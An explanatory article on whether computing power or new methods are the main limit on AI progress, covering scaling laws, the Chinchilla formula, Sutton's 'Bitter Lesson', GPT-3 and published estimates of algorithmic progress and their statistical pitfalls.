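# Whether compute or ideas are the binding constraint on AI progress

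## What compute, data and ideas each contribute to an AI model

AI models have improved because developers trained them with more computing power, more and better data, and better methods. Researchers disagree about which of these most limits progress. Some think that workable methods are plentiful and that progress is limited by the supply of chips. Others point to large gains from better methods and think good ideas are the scarce input. The answer affects how companies and governments should spend their money, and how much difference a researcher makes by publishing one idea.

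*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes data, algorithms and compute (computing power) as the "AI triad", and adds human skill as an input that all three depend on. Data is the raw material. Algorithms are the operations that developers run on it, including the model's design and training procedure, and compute carries out those operations. In this debate, "ideas" usually means algorithms together with know-how about choosing and preparing data. Any number of people can use an algorithm once they know it, whereas a chip running one company's job is unavailable to everyone else.

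### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the network processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments build up a broad store of grammar, facts and patterns of argument in the network.

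According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers then train the model further on selected examples, or reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones (reinforcement learning). Running the finished model is called inference. Reasoning systems, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, use much more compute for inference than earlier models did.

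The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. During pre-training, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, which makes two FLOP. Working backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Pre-training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP.

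In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) bases its cost estimates on a chip that can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and assumes that pre-training achieves 15 to 35 per cent of that peak. At 30 per cent, one such chip would need about 63 years to train Chinchilla, and a thousand would need a little over three weeks. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report* on the legal site Inside Privacy. That is about 170 times as much as Chinchilla.

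### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. The error in question, called the loss, measures how little probability the model gave on average to the tokens that really came next, and lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

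L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because natural text can't be predicted with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published figure and found that the original fit was wrong because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

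Because these exponents are small, improvement takes a lot of compute. Halving the second term takes about 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about 6.7 times as many tokens. Halving both takes roughly 49 times the compute and leaves E unchanged.

The formula also shows that a fixed amount of compute can go further or less far. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and saw about a fifth as much text, on roughly the same compute budget. With the corrected constants, the formula gives:

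| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, more than seven points higher than Gopher. The standard advice, from work in 2020, had been to spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should instead increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

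Scaling laws have limits. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula becomes less accurate the further a model's compute is from that of the models used to fit the formula. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 20-to-1 ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers now train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run. Loss is also different from usefulness. For example, post-training, which the formula leaves out, can make a model much better at mathematics.

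### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Researchers need a common unit to compare better methods with more chips. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed one, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Researchers train one model with the old method and another with the new method, using the same compute C, and measure the performance of both. They then estimate the larger amount of compute, C′, that the old method would have needed to match the new result. The gain is C′ divided by C, so if the old method would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

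A method that halves the compute needed for a given result has a gain of 2. Switching from Gopher's ratio of parameters to training tokens to Chinchilla's gives a gain of about that size. Under the corrected formula, a model with about 46 billion parameters, trained on about 910 billion tokens, would match Gopher's loss with half of Gopher's compute.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods used. If a developer adopts a method with a gain of 2 and triples its training compute, effective compute rises sixfold, and the new model should perform like one trained the old way with 6 times the compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Most estimates put it at several-fold a year, with very wide margins of error. Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI notes in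 *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the term "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading, because the estimates usually include gains from better data, which may be the larger part.

A gain measured in this unit holds only for a particular task. A model that has learned to use a calculator may match a far larger one at arithmetic and be no better at anything else. Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a bigger one, can also inflate the gain. The small model looks very efficient only because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the bigger one.

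The gain can also depend on scale, which is a more serious complication for this debate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. This function is flat for some methods and rises with C for others, which are called scale-dependent improvements. If a method has a gain of 2 in a small training run and 20 in a very large one, a company that adopts it and then buys enough chips for the large run will record a twentyfold gain, with no obvious way to divide the credit between the idea and the chips. Splitting progress into a share from compute and a share from algorithms assumes that f is flat.

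### Three uses of compute

A developer divides its chips between final training runs, research experiments and serving users. "Compute is the bottleneck" means something different in each case.

A developer that is short of compute for final training knows how to build a better model but lacks the chips to do it. When research compute is short, researchers have more ideas than they can test. When compute for serving users is short, the company has a good model but cannot offer it to everyone who would pay for it. The company then loses revenue, but its research slows only to the extent that the same chips could have gone to experiments.

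Research takes a larger share of compute spending than outsiders tend to assume. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of it. For two smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6 per cent (MiniMax) and 12.3 per cent (Z.ai). The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. These figures cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They are also in dollars, and final training's share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, based on press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on serving users in 2025 and $4.1 billion on research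 and training.

Experiments need so many chips partly because small tests can mislead. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many new methods look good at small scale but fail at large scale. People disagree about how much compute it takes to show that a method works. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that building the very best system requires as much compute as possible, but that proving an idea may not.

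The distinction complicates the choice between compute and ideas, because research compute is one of the inputs researchers use to produce ideas. Someone who thinks research compute is the bottleneck also thinks ideas are scarce, at least ideas that have been shown to work, and blames the scarcity on a lack of chips.

### Binding constraints, substitutes and complements

The binding constraint on AI progress is the input that would speed progress most if it increased slightly while the others stayed at their present amounts. An input can be essential without being the binding constraint. Training a language model requires both chips and a training algorithm, for example, but a company can't tell from this which of the two to spend its next million dollars on.

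Under the scaling law, doubling Gopher's parameters would lower its predicted loss by 0.011, while doubling its training text would lower it by 0.030. Either change doubles the compute, so data was the binding constraint, although more parameters would still have helped. For Chinchilla, either doubling would lower the predicted loss by about 0.017, so parameters and data constrain the result about equally and there is no single bottleneck. The binding constraint also changes over time, because a developer who relieves one shortage will eventually run into another.

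Research as a whole may be in the same position. Sutskever described to Patel several bottlenecks at once, including ideas and the means of bringing them to life, such as compute and engineering. He saw some truth in the Silicon Valley saying that ideas are cheap and execution is everything, and also in a reply he had seen online: "If ideas are so cheap, how come no one's having any ideas?"

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. Parameters and data fall in between. By the formula, a developer with only Gopher's 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla's loss, but it would need a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. No model, however large, could get below a loss of 1.95 on that much text.

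The two inputs to AI research are researchers' effort and research compute. If they are substitutes, a talented group with few chips can keep up by designing more informative small experiments. If they are complements, the group's extra ideas go untested until chips are available. Economists' formal models of research represent this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. When the inputs are complements, either one can be the constraint, so a company with more chips than good experiments to run on them would gain most from better ideas.

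### The two positions and the replaceability of an idea

On the compute view, many people have reasonable ideas, and several different methods would often do the same job. The successful ones differ in that somebody had the chips and data to try them at scale. Ideas matter, but people tend to have them once the compute to test them is available, so compute and data set the pace of progress.

People who see ideas as the binding constraint argue that, without better methods, the same hardware would have produced far weaker models. Some techniques raised capability substantially with very little compute. Anyone with enough money can buy chips, but working out what to run on them is harder.

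Both sides accept that a model needs compute, data and methods. They disagree about what a little more of each would add, and about what would have happened if a particular idea had not appeared when it did. The second disagreement is about replaceability, meaning how soon others would have found the same idea, or one as good, if its author had not published it. An idea can be replaceable because a rival group was about to publish it, or because a different method would have brought a similar gain. Replaceability is separate from the size of the gain. If three other groups were a month away from finding a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10, that method is highly replaceable. A method with a gain of only 1.5 is hardly replaceable if nobody would have found anything as good for ten years.

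## The case from AI's history that scale beats clever methods

The best-known historical argument for the compute view is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped to found reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He meant mainly search, in which a program works through many possible courses of action, and learning, in which it adjusts itself in response to data or experience. He contrasted these methods with programs into which researchers had built their own knowledge of a subject, such as the principles of good chess.

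### Sutton's four cases

The computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on very deep search and special hardware. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs and objected that people don't play by brute force. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. Besides searching, Go programs played against themselves to learn to estimate who was likely to win from a given board position.

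In the 1970s, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using statistical methods that did much more computation. Neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge and used even more computation. In computer vision, researchers once programmed machines to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Neural networks that learn their own features have replaced those programs.

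Sutton attributes the success of scale to the falling price of computation. Researchers judge a method on the machines they have during a project, where expert knowledge helps, but a few years later machines are much faster. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he used the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every 18 months, or grows about a hundredfold in ten years. At that rate, cheaper hardware would match a hand-built improvement equivalent to five times the compute in about three and a half years.

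A developer could keep the hand-built improvement and buy the faster machines too, so this arithmetic alone doesn't make the improvement worthless. Sutton's argument therefore also needs building in knowledge to interfere with scaling up compute, which he thinks it does in practice, though he accepts that it need not. Time spent on one is lost to the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program, making it harder to scale up. On this view, the compute-equivalent gain from built-in knowledge shrinks as compute grows and may eventually fall below 1. The four cases fit that claim, but Sutton gives no measurements for any of them.

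### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, persuaded many people that scale beats clever methods. It had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen described its design as an obsolete one from early 2018. OpenAI had trained the model only to predict the next token, yet it could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The training run took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what Chinchilla later used, and cost roughly $5 million.

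According to Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. One such architecture is the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3. It uses a mechanism called attention to relate each token in a text to the others.

The argument for expecting this from text prediction is that once a model has learned the easy patterns, it must learn harder ones to keep improving. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur reduces that to about 5, and at around 2 bits the model's sentences begin to make sense. Humans reach about 0.7. To close the remaining gap, a model has to get rare and difficult passages right, for example by predicting that ice cream in a freezer will freeze and not melt. Branwen found this argument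 logically sound, but until GPT-3 changed his mind he doubted that it would work in practice, since it might have needed far more text or far larger models than anyone could supply.

In a follow-up two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalled that the consensus among researchers had at first been disappointment, but that within months they were explaining that they had expected the result all along. Some doubts lasted longer. The online essay *larger language models may disappoint you* contains a forecast that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. It was wrong. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with Sutton, Patel pointed out that language models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By then developers were also using reinforcement learning to train models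 on mathematics, so this success was not due to larger pre-training runs alone.

GPT-3 is good evidence that more compute can produce new abilities with nearly the same method, but weaker evidence that compute was what the field lacked in 2020. Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, money and staff to build such a model first, yet five months after GPT-3 was announced, nobody else had published a model with more than 17 billion parameters. Branwen thought the two labs lacked the belief that it would work. He saw DeepMind as holding a weak scaling hypothesis, in which compute is mainly a tool for finding the right algorithms piece by piece.

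Branwen quotes Ilya Sutskever on the earlier rise of neural networks: "The ideas were all there". Sutskever says the missing pieces were data, compute and then the conviction that combining them with existing methods would succeed. For a company that could already afford the chips, the scarce input was a judgement about which known method would improve enough to justify a hundredfold increase in size. That judgement is arguably a research idea in itself. It was also easy to copy once OpenAI had shown the result, and by 2022 several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3.

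### General methods are also ideas

Sutton's history shows which kind of idea won, but not that such ideas were plentiful. In his account, speech recognition needed both massive computation and an idea for using it, since progress came once "a means was found to put it to good use". In vision, the winning networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image. This builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears, so researchers contributed some knowledge here too, though of a very general sort.

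Go is a mixed case as well. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was in a sense only a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, an earlier backgammon program trained by reinforcement learning, though AlphaGo also had an innovation in how it searched. DeepMind then removed the human knowledge, and the successor, AlphaZero, consistently beat AlphaGo. That fits the lesson well, but DeepMind had to work out how to train a program without that knowledge.

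Branwen answered this objection by saying that recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes text one token after another, would probably have worked too, and that the Transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency. If so, the field didn't depend on one particular invention. But efficiency is what the two sides are arguing about. Branwen acknowledged that large recurrent networks cost much more to train and are harder to engineer. A method that needs many times the compute will work eventually, but perhaps years later, so a more efficient idea can still bring progress forward by years.

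The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder takes a similar view of the period since in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. He traces next-token prediction back to the 1940s and says it took only feeble forms until attention led to the Transformer in the 2010s. Since GPT-2, he writes, architecture has "mostly taken a back seat" to training objectives, data and scale. Much of the work on data was choosing and cleaning it. For example, filtering cut one web scrape from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes by removing repeated passages, cookie notices and other rubbish.

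Language models also fit Sutton's lesson awkwardly because people wrote the text they learn from. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, objects to Sutton's analogy with games. A Go program can generate unlimited games, and the rules determine who won, so it can keep producing new information without people. A language model can generate more example summaries, but the facts in them have to keep coming from humans. If Rogers is right, compute alone can't replace human knowledge in language.

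### The projects nobody remembers

Sutton chose his cases knowing which methods had won, and he lists no project that applied a great deal of compute to a general method and failed. Such projects are easy to forget because developers seldom publish training runs that stopped improving.

Branwen reread old papers for his 2022 essay and found that one large failure was the automatic search for better network designs, which had used a lot of compute. He had been keen on this work because it promised to turn compute into performance without human experts, as Sutton recommends, but he concluded that it had been a waste compared with making a standard network bigger. He also found that other researchers had the right idea, such as training a single model on several kinds of data, but lacked the data and compute to make it succeed. Minor adjustments to existing image networks beat their work.

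There is a logical difficulty too. Sutton's claim concerns the long run and sets no date, so a defender can always answer that a losing general method needs more compute. Predictions made in advance are a better test. Branwen made several in 2022 and later added notes on how they had turned out:

| Prediction in 2022 | Branwen's later note |
|---|---|
| Neural networks take over the analysis of data in tables | Largely true |
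| The largest vision models stop falling for images altered to fool them | Not yet proven |
| Simple networks without attention may do as well at scale | Still plausible, but distinctly inferior and not used in practice |

He also observed that nobody had foreseen diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise and became the leading method from 2020. So the broad bet on large neural networks did well, but the choice of method still mattered and was hard to predict.

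### How often promising ideas work

The same dispute had surfaced before either essay, in late 2018, when people who forecast AI progress were debating online whether compute was driving it at all. Sceptics pointed to DAWNBench, a Stanford contest to train neural networks quickly and cheaply. The baseline entry on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition task, took 10 days and cost $1,112. Within a year another team did it in 18 minutes for $35. Much of the speedup came from using newer chips and more of them, but on one fixed set of eight chips the time fell from 15 hours to 3 in four months. The main techniques were already known, and the sceptics argued that researchers would have been using them all along if they were really short of compute.

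This evidence is weaker than it looks. ImageNet was by then a small problem, needing about a ten-thousandth of AlphaGo's compute, and a compute shortage would show up first on the largest problems. In addition, part of the fivefold speed-up came from switching to less precise arithmetic, which the chips could do much faster.

A more lasting contribution from that debate was a suggestion about why people disagree. Some researchers think promising ideas are hard to come up with but usually work, so they tend to see ideas as the bottleneck. Others think promising ideas are easy to come up with and usually fail. In their view, progress consists largely of ruling out the bad ones, and its speed depends on how many experiments they can run.

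If one test takes c units of compute and a fraction p of promising ideas work, finding one that works takes c/p units on average. If half of them work, that means two tests, and extra chips soon sit idle because there is nothing left to try. If one in a hundred works, it means a hundred tests, and doubling research compute roughly doubles the rate of discovery. OpenAI's Alex Paino has remarked that many methods look good at small scale and then fail at large scale, which suggests that p is low and that a convincing test takes a lot of compute.

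A low success rate supports the view that finding new ideas depends on compute, but a finished idea is still valuable. Anyone who publishes the one method in a hundred that works spares every other group the 99 failures. Skill also matters a great deal, because a researcher whose guesses succeed one time in ten finds as much as a colleague who has ten times the chips but succeeds one time in a hundred.

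In June 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon made a much stronger claim of this kind, that researchers' skill can make a 10,000-fold difference to what a given compute budget yields. A hundredfold better success rate combined with tests that use a hundredth of the compute would produce that figure. But the difference depends heavily on which teams are compared. An inexperienced team can waste almost its whole budget on a training run that fails, and a strong team will beat it by an enormous factor. The gap between two strong teams could still be small, and that gap matters for whether leading companies are short of ideas or chips.

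People on the ideas side also argue that slowing the growth in compute requirements matters more than a one-time saving. If each further step in capability takes ten times the compute, a hundredfold saving yields only two more steps. A method whose compute requirements grew more slowly would soon overtake the old one, however many chips the old method's users had. For example, a method that doubled both exponents in the corrected Chinchilla formula would cut the compute needed to halve both reducible parts of the loss from about 49 times the original amount to about 7 times.

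### What Sutton has said since

Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that search and learning had "totally won" the old argument within AI. In the same interview he called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it need not hold for the next 70 years. He regards language models as an example of the lesson because they can use enormous amounts of compute, but also as a counterexample because they depend on human text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

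He has also become one of the most prominent people arguing that the field lacks ideas. He said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that "you need fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed announced a company, Oak Lab. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) quotes Sutton's view that current deep-learning methods "need not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas". The company aims to build a system that keeps learning while in use and runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

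Sutton thinks the missing piece is continual learning. Developers normally freeze a language model's parameters before release, because updating them on one new example at a time can destroy what the model already knows. Javed called this "absolutely an algorithmic gap". He and Sutton propose giving each parameter its own learning rate, so that most barely change, and continually adding randomly initialised units to the network. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already run a trillion-parameter system on less than 2,000 watts. When the hosts asked why nobody was doing this, he said that other groups don't believe it is possible, and that large companies are tied to products and can't pursue an approach whose results get worse before they improve.

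Branwen had likewise explained the neglect of scaling before GPT-3 as a failure of belief. OpenAI then had a working model to show, which Sutton does not yet have. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he told an MIT audience the main reason he couldn't show his design at large scale was the lack of reliable continual learning. He said the field had needed it for 40 years, while computing power grew enormously. He still thinks the core of a generally intelligent system might fit into about five pages of code.

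In 2022, Branwen predicted that continual learning would simply happen if developers kept training large enough models on new data. In a later note, he wrote that scaling research still strongly supports this, though developers don't yet use this approach.

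## Estimates of algorithmic progress from published models

Sutton gave no measurements for his cases, but other researchers have since tried to measure how fast AI methods improve. They compare the release dates, approximate training compute and performance of published models to estimate how much less compute a newer model needs to do as well as an older one. For language models, most central estimates put the reduction at about 3-fold to 20-fold a year, with margins of error far wider than that range.

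### Holding performance fixed

One way to estimate algorithmic progress is to choose a level of performance, list the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measure how quickly that minimum falls. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained newer networks from public code and counted the FLOP each needed to match the score of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five guesses at the label of an ImageNet photo include the right one 79.1 per cent of the time.

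AlexNet's training took 90 passes through the images. EfficientNet, a 2019 design, matched AlexNet's accuracy after about four passes, roughly 22 times fewer, and each pass took half the compute, so the total compute needed fell 44-fold. Over seven years, that is a halving about every 15 months. Hernandez and Brown estimate 16 months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Over the same period, chips improving at the traditional Moore's law rate would have become 11 times as efficient.

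Small choices about training affect the estimated saving. AlexNet had already reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer networks' learning rate fell during training, and this alone often raised those networks' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The estimate varies by task as well. In machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years.

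The method also leaves out whatever first made a capability possible. It measures progress from AlexNet onward, so it excludes AlexNet's own advance over earlier programs. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing program, to AlphaGo's level at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Nobody has tried, so no such saving appears in the data. They therefore thought 44-fold might be a large underestimate. The omission puts those who emphasize ideas at a disadvantage, because they care most about breakthroughs of this kind.

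### Fitting a formula with a time trend

The alternative is to fit a formula to all the models, including those that set no records. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) predicted a network's ImageNet accuracy from its compute, data and year of publication. They found that better methods doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months.

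Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the same approach to text. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on standard collections of text, and started from the Chinchilla scaling law. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year:

L = E + A/(N·e^(aT))^α + B/(D·e^(bT))^β

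T is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which methods improve the use of parameters (N) and data (D), respectively. Researchers choose the constants that best reproduce the models' actual losses. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to 3-fold. A later recalculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

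Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better methods improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and they warn that some methods help only at large scale while others stop helping there. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. Compute accounts for slightly under two-thirds of that rise on a logarithmic scale.

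Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement in the models' predictions came from scale and how much from better algorithms. The benefit of better algorithms depends on whether they are added before or after the extra compute, so Ho and colleagues averaged over every possible order, using a technique from game theory called Shapley values. Larger models and more text accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the gains, and better algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, for example, scale accounted for 81 per cent and algorithms for 19 per cent. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu had attributed 25 to 70 per cent of the gains to algorithms.

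The figures for language models partly reflect how fast spending on chips grew, so they support the compute view less strongly than they appear to. Training compute was doubling about every six months. If budgets had stayed flat, there would have been less improvement, and better methods would have accounted for all of it. An input's share of past gains therefore doesn't show whether it is the binding constraint.

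### Estimates for recent models

Newer studies measure performance with benchmarks instead of loss. A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long trend, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by combining results from 38 benchmarks and 179 models. They fitted a capability score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark to all the results together. A model whose score equals a benchmark's difficulty should get about half of it right.

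They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k·ln F + b

The constant k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Comparisons of small and large models from the same family, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, the same capability therefore needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before (a reduction by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168)).

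That figure depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4-fold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20-fold. A lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so more of it is needed to match a year's improvement in methods, and the estimated rate is higher. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods for their time, whether or not these were the most capable, the central estimate was 9-fold.

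Methods and data account for more of the progress in these results than in the 2024 study. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 points a year. If training compute had stayed constant, better methods and data would still have added about 0.3 points a year, more than half of the total, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They used that relationship and a theoretical model of research to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year.

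*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate, again with the fixed-performance method. For models from 2023 to 2025, Scher measured how fast the minimum compute needed to reach a given score fell, using scores from 5 to 60, in steps of five, on an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, he settled on 20-fold.

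Scher calls this "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. It can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can train on a leading model's outputs and already know the result is possible. A high catch-up rate therefore doesn't mean the leading company's next model will improve as quickly.

Anson Ho reviewed these studies in his 2026 overview for Epoch AI. His best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress, counting both pre-training and post-training, was about 10-fold a year, and he said this guess might change from day to day.

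| Source | Measure of performance | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from several studies | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | Ten benchmarks averaged | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

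The ranges for Epoch AI and Scher are 80 per cent intervals, and the others are based on 95 per cent intervals.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two more figures close to the lowest estimates in this table. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about 4-fold a year. A study of falling AI model prices attributed about 3-fold a year to more efficient algorithms. But prices reflect the cost of running a model rather than training it, so the second figure may be close to the table's estimates only by coincidence.

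### Selection bias

Whitfill (2025) makes the most serious statistical criticism in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The 2024 study assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, which is clearly false. If the companies with the best methods also use the most compute and data, the fit attributes gains from methods to scale and underestimates algorithmic progress. If companies with better methods use less, perhaps because they can lead the market without a huge training run, the fit overestimates it. In Whitfill's simulation, a true rate of 45 per cent a year was estimated as 16.5 per cent when better methods went with larger datasets, and as 93 per cent when they went with smaller ones.

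Whitfill's rough check using real numbers suggests that the 2024 study overestimated algorithmic progress. Controlled experiments put the scaling law's exponent for data at about 0.37, whereas the study's fit put it at about 0.04. The yearly rate is the time trend divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the logarithmic growth rate nine times too high. Correcting such an error would reduce a 3-fold yearly improvement to about 13 per cent, and better methods would then be a minor influence compared with chips. Ho has called the criticism potentially devastating to his own paper.

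The error is probably less than ninefold, though, because the two exponents describe different curves. The 2024 study generally left the irreducible loss E out of its fits, and without E the curve has to be much flatter. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, doubling Chinchilla's training text lowers its total loss by less than 1 per cent, equivalent to an exponent of about 0.01. Leaving out E should therefore produce an exponent far below 0.37 even without selection bias. It also shrinks the fitted time trend, so the ratio of the trend to the exponent need not change much, and Ho and colleagues report that including E made little difference to their halving times. Whitfill's general point is still valid, and the bias could go in either direction.

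### Choosing the threshold

Estimates that hold performance fixed depend on the level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how long the compute needed for image recognition took to halve at different levels of accuracy. It took 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy, 5.4 months at 84 per cent and only 0.67 months at 88 per cent. The last figure is equivalent to a roughly 250,000-fold reduction a year. An old method's accuracy levels off as compute grows, so it would need an almost unlimited amount to reach a high enough target, and any newer method that gets there appears to save an enormous amount of compute.

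Scher's results vary just as widely, from about 2-fold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another. The series behind the 30,000-fold figure begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less. The gap reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies rather than a week of improvement in methods.

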